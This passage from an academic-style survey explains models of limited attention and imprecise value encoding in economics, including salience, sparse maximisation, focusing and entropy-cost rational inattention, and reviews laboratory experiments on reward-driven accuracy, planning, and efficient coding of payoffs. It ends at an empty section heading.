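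An agent that merges states weights outcomes by attention instead of probability. Suppose an advertisement for insurance makes the agent think of the bad outcome three times as often as the good one. The average position falls to 3.5 and the agent values the gamble at about 12, even if it knows that the outcomes are equally likely.

Netzer and colleagues also find that even an agent that decodes correctly should consider unlikely outcomes more often than their probability alone would suggest. Precision matters only when the gamble and the alternative are nearly equal in value. An extreme outcome that is also likely usually makes the gamble clearly good or clearly bad, so the extreme outcomes in close decisions tend to be unlikely. The agent measures extreme amounts least precisely and compensates by measuring them more often. The agent therefore has an attention structure over states in the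 strict sense.

### Models in which attention weights attributes

An agent that only has to choose can use less precision by encoding how its options differ instead of how good each one is. Woodford notes that the senses often encode contrasts, and that an agent that encodes value this way may value an option differently depending on the options presented with it. In several economic models, the available options determine how much attention each attribute receives, which has a similar effect.

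*Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2018) gives the example of a choice between two bottles of wine. One has a quality of 30 and a price of 20, and the other has a quality of 20 and a price of 10. A buyer whose utility is quality minus price should be indifferent between them, since each gives her 10. She should also be indifferent in a restaurant that charges 60 and 50 for the same bottles, because the better wine still costs 10 more. In the models below, the buyer multiplies quality and price by attention weights before subtracting price from quality.

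In the salience model of Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, an attribute stands out when it is far from the average among the options, relative to its size. One formula they use for the salience of an attribute with value x and average x̄ is

S(x, x̄) = |x − x̄| / (|x| + |x̄| + θ)

where θ is a constant that we can set to zero. In the shop, the better bottle's price has a salience of 5/35, or 0.14, and its quality 5/55, or 0.09. In the restaurant, the salience of its price falls to 0.04. The other bottle follows the same pattern, so price stands out in the shop and quality stands out in the restaurant.

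The most salient attribute gets a weight proportional to δ and the next a weight proportional to δ², where δ is at most 1. If δ is 0.5 and the weights average 1, they are 4/3 and 2/3. In the shop, the buyer values the better bottle at (2/3 × 30) − (4/3 × 20), or about −6.7, and the cheaper one at 0, so she buys the cheaper one. In the restaurant the weights swap, and she buys the better bottle because she values it at 0 and the cheaper one at about −6.7.

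Gabaix's own model, sparse maximisation, makes attention depend on how much an attribute could change the choice. The agent picks each weight m between 0 and 1 to minimise

½(1 − m)² b²σ² + κm

where b is how much the attribute matters, σ² is how much it varies across the options and κ is the cost of attention. The solution is

m = max(0, 1 − κ/(b²σ²))

This has the same form as the farmer's attention, but the agent doesn't receive noisy signals. Gabaix avoids the regress of deciding how to decide by having the agent choose its weights for a simplified problem in which attributes vary independently. The agent still needs to know b and σ² for each attribute, including the ones it then ignores.

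Quality and price both have a variance of 25 in the shop and in the restaurant. If κ is 5, each gets a weight of 0.8, and the buyer is indifferent in both places.

In Kőszegi and Szeidl's focusing model, the weight on an attribute depends on the gap between the best and worst options:

m = A(max x − min x)

where A is an increasing function. The gap is 10 for quality and 10 for price in both places, so this buyer is indifferent too.

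That changes if the shop divides the price into instalments. Suppose the better bottle costs five payments of 4 and the cheaper one five payments of 2, and the buyer treats each payment as a separate attribute. Each payment has a variance of only 1, so the sparse buyer gives it no weight and chooses the better wine. She would still choose it at five payments of 6, paying an extra 20 for quality worth an extra 10. In the focusing model, suppose A(10) = 1 and A(2) = 0.6. The extra quality counts as 10 and the extra payments count as only 6, so this buyer also chooses the better wine. In the salience model, dividing both prices by five leaves their salience unchanged, and price still stands out more than quality.

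| | Salience | Sparse maximisation | Focusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, single payment | Cheaper wine | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Restaurant, single payment | Better wine | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Shop, five instalments | Cheaper wine | Better wine | Better wine |

The effect of instalments depends on the buyer counting each payment as a separate attribute. If she added the payments up first, she would be indifferent again under sparse maximisation and focusing. The formulas don't specify how people divide a choice into attributes, so these models need a separate theory of that.

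It is also uncertain whether larger gaps get more weight. Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein propose a model in which a wider range makes people less sensitive to each unit of difference. If A(10) were 0.6 and A(2) were 1, the extra quality would count as 6 and the extra payments as 10, so the buyer would choose the cheaper wine.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer apply salience to gambles by weighting states instead of attributes. Many people prefer a certain 2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The state in which the gamble pays nothing stands out most. The state in which it pays 2,500 comes next, so the model discounts its weight by a factor δ. People choose the certain amount if 0.01 × 2,400 is greater than δ × 0.33 × 100, which is true when δ is below about 0.73.

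Removing a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 from both options leaves a choice between a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 and a 34 per cent chance of 2,400. The most salient state is now the one in which the first gamble pays 2,500 and the second pays nothing, so the same agent switches to the first gamble, as most people do. The salience model attributes this switch to a shift of attention between states, whereas Buchak's theory explains similar choices as caution about risk.

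### What the weights mean

When the buyer chooses the better wine in the restaurant, an observer can't tell whether she gave too little attention to the price or really cares less about money when she eats out. Her choice depends on attention multiplied by utility, and many combinations of the two give the same result.

If she has a stable utility and the weights are errors about it, she really values what she would choose with full attention. Gabaix usually interprets the weights this way. Balzer and Young (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Perception*, extend the idea to people's knowledge of their own valuations. A car buyer who makes no effort might notice the car's appearance but not its engine, and mistake the resulting impression for her true valuation. She makes the effort only when the expected benefit is large enough. On this view, her careless choices are poor evidence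 of what she wants, and better information could make her better off by her own standards.

Woodford also assumes that options have a true value to the agent, but he treats biased valuations as the best use of limited precision. If the agent that values an option worth 14 at 12 stopped adjusting its signals, it would be less accurate on average unless the signals also improved. But its adjustment suits only the environment it expects. If options improved until their average worth was 14 and the agent still expected 10, it would undervalue the typical option by 2 until it learned the new average. In Netzer and colleagues' model, the needle may suit the environment well, but an agent that merges states decodes it wrongly, so the utility function that fits its choices isn't what it wants to maximise.

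Loewenstein and Wojtowicz argue that attention can be part of utility itself. Everyone knows they will die, but the knowledge hurts mainly when they think about it, and a meal gives more pleasure to someone who concentrates on the taste. If attending to the wine makes the restaurant customer enjoy it more, she may be correct to give its quality extra weight. She has no true valuation independent of her attention, and the value of an option to her depends partly on what it will make her think about.

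This differs from the older idea that people get utility from their beliefs. Investors check their accounts less often when the market is down, even at weekends, when the market is closed and there are no new prices to learn. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz conclude that the investors are avoiding thoughts about losses they already know of, rather than avoiding news.

Gabaix suggests a way to include this in the sparse model. If x is good or bad news, the attention it gets becomes

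m = max(0, 1 − κ/(b²σ² + ηbx))

as long as b²σ² + ηbx is positive, and zero otherwise. Here η measures how much the agent enjoys attending to good news. If b = 1, σ² = 4, κ = 2 and η = 1, good news of +1 gets attention of 0.6 and bad news of −1 gets 0.33, compared with 0.5 for both if η were zero. The agent seems to need to know whether news is good before deciding how closely to look at it. That makes sense for investors who already know how their shares have done, but less sense for someone opening an envelope.

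These interpretations matter for policies such as gruesome pictures on cigarette packets. If smokers underestimate the harm because they give it too little attention, the pictures help them do what they really want. But Loewenstein and Wojtowicz point out that most smokers already know the risks. If the pictures work by making smoking less pleasant, a government should weigh the distress they cause against the benefit to health.

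## Laboratory tests of whether attention follows what is at stake

If attention takes effort and people allocate it well, they should look harder when more depends on what they see. In the experiment with faint tones, a higher reward did not make the listener hear better. But that reward favoured one answer over the other, so the listener could earn more just by answering differently. In more recent experiments, either right answer earns the same reward, so people can earn more only by being right more often.

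### Rewards and accuracy

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed 52 people screens of 100 red and blue balls. Each screen was equally likely to have 49 or 51 red balls, and people had to choose the action that matched. A right answer earned a 5, 40, 70 or 95 per cent chance of winning $40. Dean and Neligh varied the chance rather than the prize because, in expected utility theory, twice the chance is worth exactly twice as much, but twice the money may not be. Each person saw 50 screens at each reward level. There was no time limit, so people could count the balls to be sure, and a few in these experiments did.

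As the reward rose, people answered correctly 67, 71, 72 and then 75 per cent of the time. This is hard to explain if perception is fixed. Someone with a given impression of the screen does best to choose whichever colour seems more common, whatever the reward, so they can be right more often only by forming a better impression.

People might instead see equally well at every reward but answer more carelessly when little is at stake. Dean and Neligh tested this with a different experiment on 28 people. Option a paid 50 points whatever the screen showed. Option b paid slightly more (52 or 55 points, depending on the group) if there were 51 red balls and much less (30 or 40) if there were 49. With only these two options, looking closely was hardly worth the effort. Dean and Neligh then added option c, which paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51.

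When there were 51 red balls, people chose b 28 per cent of the time without c and 56 per cent of the time with it. If people's perception had stayed the same and they had chosen with some randomness, adding c could have lowered b's share but not raised it. Option c probably gave people a reason to look, and some of those who looked found that b was best. When there were 49 red balls, the share choosing b hardly changed (5 per cent without c and 7 per cent with it).

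### Testing for optimal attention without knowing its cost

An experimenter can see what people choose but not how much effort it took them. Caplin and Dean (2014) addressed this in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* by proving that some cost of attention can explain a person's choices if and only if the choices meet two conditions. The person couldn't do better by always replacing one action with another, and couldn't earn more in total by swapping the attention they gave to different problems.

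Suppose someone gets one problem right 70 per cent of the time for a reward of 10, and another right 60 per cent of the time for a reward of 20. On average they earn 7 from the first and 12 from the second, or 19 in total. If they had swapped how carefully they looked at the two problems, they would have earned 6 and 14, or 20 in total. The swap wouldn't have changed their total effort, so no assumption about how much effort attention takes can explain what they did.

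When both right answers pay the same, the second condition requires only that people be no less accurate when the reward is higher. Caplin and Dean's own experiment on 46 people fits this, with accuracy rising from 62 per cent for a $2 reward to 77 per cent for a $30 reward. In Dean and Neligh's experiment, 81 per cent of people showed no significant violation of either condition.

These tests are easy to pass. Someone who ignored the rewards would pass, because their accuracy would never fall. So would someone who believed that looking helps only half as much as it does, since they would behave exactly like a person who judged the benefit correctly but found looking twice as effortful. Passing the tests therefore shows that a person's attention is consistent, but not that it is optimal.

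Another of Caplin and Dean's experiments tests more directly whether people attend to some states more than others. They showed 24 people screens with 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls. In one problem, telling 29 from 31 was worth 10 and telling 69 from 71 was worth 1. In another, these values were swapped. People were right 73 per cent of the time about the pair worth 10 and 65 per cent about the pair worth 1.

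Unlike the farmer, these people ranked states in the strict sense. Their weighting was also adjustable, since it changed when the rewards did. But the task made this easy, because people can see at a glance whether a screen has about 30 red balls or about 70, and then decide how carefully to count. The two pairs also never competed for attention on the same screen. When both pairs were worth 10, people judged each pair correctly about as often as when only that pair was worth 10 (75 against 77 per cent for the smaller numbers, and 69 against 68 for the larger).

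### Where the entropy cost fails

So far the experiments fit rational inattention in general, but not its most common version, in which the cost of information is proportional to mutual information.

One problem is that people respond too weakly to rewards. In a task with two equally likely states, the entropy cost implies that

log[p / (1 − p)] = r/λ

where p is the probability of being right, r is the reward and λ is the unit cost of information. One observation is enough to fix λ. If someone is right 67 per cent of the time for a 5 per cent chance of the prize, they should be right more than 99 per cent of the time for a 40 per cent chance. Dean and Neligh's subjects managed 71 per cent. Working backwards from their 75 per cent at the highest reward, they should have been right only about 51 per cent of the time at the lowest.

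Average accuracy can be misleading. If half the people counted every ball and the other half guessed, the average would be 75 per cent at every reward, even if each person had an entropy cost, very low for the counters and very high for the guessers. In the experiment, some people were right nearly every time even for the smallest reward, and others were near 50 per cent even for the largest. So Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at one reward with their accuracy at another. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly weaker response to the reward than the entropy cost predicts, and only 8 showed a stronger one.

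The entropy cost also does not depend on how alike the states look. In a further experiment, 23 people judged whether the number of red balls fell in the lower or upper half of a range centred on about 50. The payoffs were the same for every number within a half, so the entropy cost implies that people should be right equally often about each of them. Instead, the chance of a right answer rose by about 3 percentage points with each ball further from 50. This confirms the objection that similar states are harder to tell apart.

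The model is better at predicting when people stop looking. It predicts that an agent with an entropy cost learns nothing once one state is likely enough. Dean and Neligh told 54 people that one state had a probability of 50, 60, 75 or 85 per cent. They used each person's choices at 50 per cent to work out when, according to the model, that person should stop looking and always choose the likelier state. Of those who should have stopped, roughly 30 per cent did, compared with at most 13 per cent of those who should have kept looking.

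The prediction is right about the direction, but most people kept choosing the less likely state some of the time when they should have stopped. They gained little by this. When the likelier state had a probability of 85 per cent, people were right about 85 per cent of the time on average, which they could have achieved by always choosing that state without looking.

In the version that Dean and Neligh published in 2023, the best-fitting model still assumes that information takes effort to acquire, but it allows more flexible responses to rewards and makes some states harder to tell apart than others.

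### Attention to likely places

An older experiment, which Woodford describes, raises a different difficulty. In 1977, Shaw and Shaw briefly showed people an E, a T or a V at one of eight places around a circle and asked them to report which letter they had seen. Wherever a letter appeared, it was equally likely to be any of the three. People knew beforehand how likely a letter was to appear at each place.

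When all eight places were equally likely, three of the four people tested were about equally accurate at each. When the top and bottom of the circle became the likeliest places, the same three became more accurate there and less accurate at the least likely places, on the left and right. They probably didn't do this by moving their eyes, because looking towards the top would have made the bottom harder to see. (The fourth person favoured certain places for no good reason.)

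This looks like just what rational inattention should predict, but with the entropy cost it predicts equal accuracy everywhere. Let πᵢ be the probability that the letter appears at place i, and eᵢ the probability of misreading it there. Assume that people always notice where the letter is. They then choose the errors to minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ [eᵢ − θh(eᵢ)]

where θ is the price of information and h(eᵢ) is the uncertainty that remains about the letter. The probability πᵢ multiplies both the harm from errors and the saving from looking less closely, so it makes no difference to the best eᵢ. A rare place matters less, but being ready to read a letter there also costs less, because the agent pays only when a letter appears.

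Woodford's solution is to base the cost of attention on the most information that a person's way of looking could convey if the letters appeared in whatever places maximized that amount. Watching a place closely therefore costs as much when letters rarely appear there as when they often do. Similarly, a guard paid by the hour costs the same at a quiet door as at a busy one, whereas a guard paid per visitor costs less at the quiet door.

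La'O (2012), in *Discussion of "Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice"*, simplifies the problem to two letters and two places, which makes the costs easy to compare. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and θ is 0.5 per nat.

| Probability of the two places | Accuracy with the entropy cost | Accuracy with Woodford's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 88% and 88% | 88% and 88% |
| 90% and 10% | 88% and 88% | 95% and 63% |

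La'O points out that assuming a different information cost for each place would also produce unequal accuracy. Woodford's version is more convincing because it leaves less room to adjust the model after seeing the data. But the data came from four people, and one person's results didn't fit.

*Statistical learning of spatiotemporal regularities dynamically guides visual attention across space* provides more recent evidence for the behaviour itself. In its experiments, people learned that a target was most likely to appear at one place after one interval and at another place after a different interval. They responded faster or more accurately at both places than elsewhere, and the advantage at each place depended partly on the timing. The weight they gave each place therefore changed within a trial.

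### Whether people have a fixed amount of attention

In Sims's original model, the agent has a fixed capacity, which it can move from one thing to another but not increase. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tests a general form of this idea, in which a person has a fixed set of ways to look at a problem. A reward can affect which one the person picks, but it can't add new ones.

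When all right answers earn the same reward, the best way of looking is the most accurate one available, whatever the size of the reward. A person with a fixed capacity has the same ways of looking available at every reward, so they should be equally accurate at each. In Dean and Neligh's ball task, people could have earned more at the lowest reward by looking as they did at the highest, so the same ways of looking can't have been available at both. Caplin and colleagues also applied this test to four other tasks.

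| Task | Change in accuracy from low to high rewards | Fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Telling 49 from 51 red balls | 67% to 75% | Rejected |
| Judging whether seven-sided or nine-sided shapes are commoner | 63% to 68% | Rejected |
| Counting between 38 and 42 dots | Up about 24 percentage points | Rejected |
| Judging whether three or four of seven equations are correct | 83% to 84% | Not rejected |
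| Judging an angle of 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees | Little or none | Not rejected |

The dots and the angles make a useful comparison because the same 81 people did both tasks. People can recount the dots to be surer of their answer, but looking at an angle for longer doesn't help much. The shapes show a similar pattern. When one kind of shape outnumbered the other by six, higher rewards raised accuracy from 72 to 80 per cent, but when the difference was only one shape, accuracy went from 58 to 59 per cent. The result for the equations is harder to interpret because people already did well for the smallest reward and had less room to improve.

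The test rejects only a fixed capacity for a particular task. The people judging the balls had no time limit, so they may have taken in information at the same rate as before and just looked for longer. They may also have shifted attention to the task from unrelated thoughts. A person whose total capacity never changes, but who divides it between the experiment and everything else on their mind, would also fail the test. The experiments therefore leave open whether the person as a whole is more like the farmer who buys information at a price or the one who is limited to 2 bits.

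Caplin and colleagues mention a similar result for an algorithm that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. When researchers varied the penalties used to train it, its predictions failed the fixed-capacity test but met Caplin and Dean's two conditions.

### Whether people know what attention is worth to them

Someone who underestimates the benefit of looking can pass Caplin and Dean's tests. An experimenter can catch this mistake only by measuring the benefit separately and comparing it with what people will pay for it. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues did this in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (2023) for tools that make it easier to attend, such as reminders.

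In one experiment, 2,306 people could earn a bonus by completing an online survey during a certain week. The week began between two days and six weeks later, so they had to remember to do it. Before learning their bonus and delay, they said how much they would pay for three reminder emails under each possible bonus and delay.

Bronchetti and colleagues looked at how the price people offered for the reminder emails changed with the bonus. Comparing the price itself with the emails' benefit would have been misleading, because some people may dislike getting emails and others may find them comforting. If reminders raise the chance of completing the survey by 29 percentage points, an extra dollar of bonus makes them worth about 29 cents more, whether or not people like getting them.

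Reminders raised completion by 29 percentage points when the bonus was $3 or $4, and by 16 points when it was $11 or $12. They probably helped less at the higher bonus because people were already trying harder to remember. But an extra dollar of bonus raised what people would pay for reminders by only 7 cents at the lower bonus and 2 cents at the higher one. Overall, people acted as if reminders had about a sixth of their real effect.

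Bronchetti and colleagues used a task closer to counting balls. They asked 1,465 people whether an image showed more correct or incorrect equations. The normal image had 100 equations, with a 60–40 split. Some people could pay for an easier version with 10 equations, and others for one with a 95–5 split.

| Easier version | Gain in accuracy | Extra payment per dollar of reward, if people judged the gain correctly | Actual extra payment, first round | Second round |
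|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equations | 19 points | 19 cents | 10 cents | 3 cents |
| 95–5 split | 26 points | 26 cents | −1 cent | 3 cents |

For the shorter version, practice made people's valuations worse, mostly among people whose feedback showed they had done at least as well on the long images as on the short ones. Each round had only about three images of each kind, so these results must often have been luck, and people seem to have read too much into them.

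A field experiment with 1,373 students and alumni taking an online coding course gave similar results. Participants could use a tool that put lessons in their calendars. Higher rewards for finishing lessons made them use the tool more, but apparently by less than was optimal. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out optimal use.

These results are evidence against the claim that people allocate attention optimally, but they weigh more heavily against some versions of it than others. A person can look at an image for about the right amount of time without knowing how much easier a shorter one would be. The results are a bigger problem for models in which people plan their future attention, because those models assume that people know how attentive they will be. And if people misjudge how much a reminder helps them, they may well misjudge how much another minute of looking would help.

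The results also slightly weaken the defence that people learn the best allocation from experience. The effect is only slight because a dozen or so images give people little practice compared with the personnel manager's hundreds of CVs a day.

### What people notice when they plan

In the experiments above, the experimenter decided what there was to look at. A person planning a route has to decide which parts of the scene to think about at all. Ho and colleagues (2022), in *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan*, treat this as a choice between simplified versions of the problem, each of which includes some obstacles and leaves out others. The value of a simplified version c is

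V(c) = U(c) − C(c)

where U(c) is how well a plan based on c works in the real maze, and C(c) increases with the number of obstacles in c.

Suppose a woman wants to cross a cluttered room, and keeping each piece of furniture in mind takes her as much effort as one more step. A sofa blocks the direct route. She could go around it on the left, but a bookcase blocks that route further on. The route on the right passes a small table but is clear.

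| Furniture she thinks about | Steps she takes | Steps plus mental effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Sofa | 15 | 16 |
| Sofa and bookcase | 12 | 14 |
| Sofa, bookcase and table | 12 | 15 |

If she thinks only about the sofa, she goes left and has to turn back. She does best to think about both the sofa and the bookcase. She then goes right, walking straight past the table and never coming near the bookcase. She should remember the table better if people notice whatever is near their path, but the bookcase better if the model is right.

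Ho and colleagues had people move through mazes on a screen and then say how aware they had been of each obstacle. In one version, the obstacles disappeared as soon as people began to move, so they had to plan the whole route first. Other versions tested people's memory of the obstacles. Some mazes included important obstacles that, like the bookcase, were far from the best route. People were more aware of the obstacles that the model includes, and remembered them better, than the others.

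The main rival explanations are that people notice what is close to their route, or that they search the full maze and remember the parts they searched. Ho and colleagues calculated the predictions of several such explanations, and their own model still helped predict people's answers after they controlled for these. This is good evidence that usefulness for the plan affects what people notice, but weaker evidence that people find the best simplification. It also leaves open how they could find it. Even seven obstacles allow 128 simplified versions of the maze, and comparing them all would be much more work than planning a route through the full maze.

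One possible answer is that people attend to regions of a maze instead of choosing obstacles one by one. *How Attention Simplifies Mental Representations for Planning* (da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming, 2025) used similar mazes and found that what people noticed depended heavily on which obstacles were close together. People also found it easier to simplify a maze when the obstacles that mattered were on the same side of it. This suggests that a useless obstacle gets attention if it stands next to a useful one. The effect varied considerably from person to person. Choosing a region is much easier than choosing a set of obstacles, but it simplifies the maze well only if the things that matter happen to be near each other.

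People also have to decide how far ahead to look and in what order. In *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources in Human Planning*, Callaway and colleagues (2022) had people choose a route through a branching set of places, each with a hidden reward or loss. People clicked on a place to reveal what it held, so their clicks recorded what they considered and when. Callaway and colleagues compared these clicks with the strategy that gets the most from planning after subtracting the cost of each step. To find that strategy, they worked out the value of computation over the whole plan instead of one step ahead.

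No simple rule, such as always exploring the most promising route so far, was close to the best strategy in every version of the task. People changed their approach between versions roughly as the best strategy does, but they also departed from it systematically. The method lets researchers observe planning by making people search for information, and people may plan differently when all the information is visible from the start and they only have to think.

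Like the experiments with rewards, these studies show how people allocate attention when some things matter more than others. They can't show that every limited agent must do the same. People share one kind of eye and one kind of brain, and they may be selective for reasons unrelated to limited capacity, such as the need to settle on one action. Some subjects with limited capacity didn't rank what was in front of them. When a letter was equally likely to appear at any of eight places, three of Shaw and Shaw's four subjects made many mistakes, but about equally often at each place.

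## Laboratory tests of how values are encoded and what gaze does to choice

When people judge a screen of red and blue balls, there is a right answer, so an experimenter can identify their errors. The experimenter can't check their valuation of a chocolate bar this way, because only the eater knows how good it is, and even the eater may be unsure. To test whether people perceive value as imprecisely as they perceive the balls, researchers therefore examine how often people change their minds, what shifts their average choice, and where they look before choosing.

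### Small gambles and sure amounts

If the brain encodes money noisily on a logarithmic scale, doubling every amount in a choice should leave the choice unchanged. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, tested this on 20 students. Each made several hundred choices between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58 per cent chance of a prize one to four times as large. The amounts were awkward numbers, which discouraged mental arithmetic. Each choice came up several times in random order, which showed how consistently the students answered.

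In their model, the probability of taking the gamble is

Φ( [log(X/C) − (1/β) log(1/p)] / (√2 ν) )

where C is the sure amount, X the prize, p the chance of winning it and ν the noise in each encoded amount. As before, β is the factor by which noise shrinks estimates towards the average. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns 0 into 50 per cent and −1 into 16 per cent.

Suppose the sure amount is $10, so a fair prize is $17.24. If ν is 0.25 and β is 0.8, the person accepts the fair gamble 35 per cent of the time and is indifferent when the prize is $19.76. If the noise doubles and the person's expectations stay the same, β falls to 0.5. The person accepts the fair gamble only 22 per cent of the time and is indifferent when the prize is $29.73. More noise therefore makes choices both more random and more cautious.

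The students' choices depended almost entirely on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. For 19 of the 20 students, the evidence favoured one curve for all the sure amounts over a separate curve for each. The main exception was at the largest sure amount, $31.40, where choices varied less with the prize. Khaw and colleagues suggest that students may not have expected prizes above $50. Their model also fitted the choices better than standard models that combine a curved utility for money with random error.

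The good fit doesn't show that noise caused the caution, because someone who really disliked risk, and whose choices varied in the same way with the ratio, would produce a curve with the same slope and midpoint. Better evidence is that the students who chose more randomly also tended to be more cautious, which Garcia and colleagues found too when they repeated the experiment. But people who differ in noise may differ in other ways. A stronger test is to change the noise and see if the same person's caution changes.

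### Making an amount harder to perceive

De Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, did this by showing the two options one after the other, so that people had to hold the first in memory. Thirty people in a brain scanner chose between a sure amount of 5 to 28 Swiss francs and a 55 per cent chance of a larger amount. They saw the amounts as clouds of one-franc coins.

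Memory should add noise to the first amount and pull it further towards the average, so a small prize should look better if it comes first, and a large prize worse. The choices fitted this prediction. When the gamble came first, the estimates imply that people were indifferent between a sure 5 francs and a gamble with a prize of about 8.6 francs, slightly less than the fair 9.1, and that they wanted a prize of about 75 francs to give up a sure 28, although 51 would have been fair.

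The first of these figures is too imprecise to show that people sought risk at small stakes. But the order of the options affected choices at every stake, which a fixed taste for risk can't explain. A version with ordinary numerals gave similar results.

These choices depended on the size of the stakes as well as on the ratio, which seems to contradict Khaw and colleagues' result, but the model accounts for both results. If the two amounts are equally noisy, they shrink by the same proportion on the logarithmic scale, so the size of the stakes cancels out, but it doesn't cancel out if one amount is noisier than the other.

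De Hollander and colleagues also measured how precisely activity in the intraparietal cortex, a region involved in judging number, represented the first amount. When the representation was noisier, people's choices were less consistent and further from risk-neutral. This part of the evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't manipulate the brain activity. A moment of drowsiness, for example, could blur the representation and independently disrupt the choice.

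### Whether precision follows the range of payoffs

Efficient coding also predicts that people distinguish amounts more finely when they expect a narrow range. In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, Frydman and Jin (2020) had 150 students each make 600 choices between a sure amount and an even chance of a prize. In one half, sure amounts ran from $8 to $12 and prizes from $16 to $24. In the other half, both ranges were three times as wide, with the same averages. Thirty choices appeared in both halves, which let Frydman and Jin compare responses to identical options.

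In these shared choices, adding a dollar to the sure amount made people 18.6 percentage points more likely to take it in the narrow condition and 13.7 points more likely in the wide one. People also answered faster in the narrow condition (1.97 seconds versus 2.20). These comparisons are between people who started with different ranges. When the range switched halfway through, people's behaviour changed in the predicted direction, but by less than the difference between the groups.

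Sensitivity fell by only about a quarter. It should have fallen much more if people had spread the same precision over a range three times as wide. They may have adapted only partly, or much of the randomness may have come from somewhere other than encoding.

In a second task, the students sorted two-digit numbers as above or below a reference number. They were faster and more accurate with numbers they had seen often. The task is useful because it involves no taste for risk. People who were noisier in one task also tended to be noisier in the other, though the correlation was only 0.30. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, extend the theory from payoffs to probabilities. The theory predicts that people will also judge probabilities more accurately when they expect to encounter them.

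Hertel, Igan and Smith (2023), in *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)*, reanalysed the data from the gambling task. They reproduced the main result but dispute what it means. If people had been learning the range, their sensitivity should have changed with experience, but Hertel and colleagues found no sign of this. After they controlled for the amounts in the previous choice, the difference between the ranges was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that people were reacting to what they had just seen.

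The absence of learning is weak evidence, since each student made only 30 of the shared choices in each half and may have adapted during the 30 practice choices. The result about the previous choice is more serious, as is another from Frydman and Jin's second experiment, which made either large or small prizes more common. They found that people gambled more when large prizes were common, as efficient coding predicts. But Hertel and colleagues found that people were less sensitive to the amounts they saw more often, the opposite of what efficient coding predicts. A later version, Hertel and Smith (2023), keeps these conclusions.

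It is therefore fairly clear that the amounts people have recently seen affect how they respond to the same gamble, but much less clear that people adjust their precision to the whole distribution of amounts.

Recordings from neurons provide more direct evidence about encoding. *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward* (Schütt, Kim and Ma, 2024) reports that dopamine neurons in mice and macaques respond more steeply when rewards span a narrower range. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) describes a similar adjustment in neurons that encode the value of juices offered to monkeys. If the range of amounts offered of one juice doubles, each extra drop raises the firing rate half as much.

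The monkeys' preferences between juices did not change, so later stages in the brain must correct for the new scale. Without the correction, that juice would have seemed half as valuable.

### Foods and the pull away from the typical

Researchers in Switzerland tested efficient coding on foods, whose value, unlike a sum of money, has no exact size. They had 38 people rate 64 supermarket foods, then rate them all again without warning. The people later chose between pairs of the foods. They were less likely to choose the food they had rated higher if their ratings of the two had varied more between rounds, even when the average gap between the ratings was the same. The ratings therefore seem to have varied because people were uncertain how good the foods were, and not just because they used the rating scale carelessly.

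Another 24 people saw each food once for 0.9 seconds and once for 2.6 seconds. If noise only shrinks values towards the average, a shorter look should pull every rating that way. Efficient coding predicts that it should push some ratings away from the average. The animal described earlier had ten divisions on its dial, with six covering the common foods worth 40 to 60 and two covering everything above. A food worth about 58 belongs in the highest of the six narrow divisions. If the animal misreads it by one division downwards, it seems to be worth 55, but one division upwards makes it seem to be worth 70. On average, these errors make the food seem better than it is.

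The brain's expectation that foods of extreme value are rare counteracts this effect. In the model that combines the two effects, a shorter look pushes ratings away from the typical value when they start near it and towards it when they start far away. The actual ratings showed this pattern, which simple shrinkage towards the typical value does not easily explain. But the sample was small, and the researchers had to estimate both the foods' true worth and people's expectations from the same ratings.

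### Whether the noise is in the options or in the comparison

All these models assume that people form a noisy impression of each amount or option and then compare the impressions. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, tested whether the comparison itself adds errors. They showed 112 people seven pairs of numbers, one pair at a time, and asked which side had the higher average. People earned more for better answers. Each condition used the same numbers on each side but paired them differently.

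An example with three pairs shows why pairing might matter. Suppose the left side has 20, 40 and 60, and the right side has 22, 42 and 62. The right side's total is 6 higher however the numbers are paired.

| Pairs (left and right) | Right side's lead in each pair | Choice if the person counts pairs won | Choice if the person squares each lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 22, 40 and 42, 60 and 62 | 2, 2, 2 | Right | Right |
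| 20 and 42, 40 and 62, 60 and 22 | 22, 22, −38 | Right | Left |
| 20 and 62, 40 and 22, 60 and 42 | 42, −18, −18 | Left | Right |

Someone who added up each side separately would do equally well with every pairing. People in the experiment were right 74 per cent of the time when the paired numbers were close together, but 52 to 53 per cent of the time when they were further apart, which is little better than guessing. Showing each pair for 0.9 seconds instead of 0.5 made almost no difference.

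The participants fell into two groups of similar size. Everyone in one group gave large gaps too little weight for their size, and some came close to just counting pairs. Many in the other group gave them slightly too much. Kőszegi and Szeidl's model gives larger gaps more weight per unit, while Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein's model gives them less, and each may describe some people. For most people in both groups, large gaps also made the comparison noisier.

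The design encouraged people to compare the two numbers directly, because they appeared side by side and vanished within a second. The experiment shows that comparison can be a large source of error, but not that it is the main one when people can study each option for as long as they like. In Frydman and Jin's data, by contrast, the range affected responses to the sure amount and to the prize separately, which is consistent with people encoding each amount separately.

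### The gaze-weighted model

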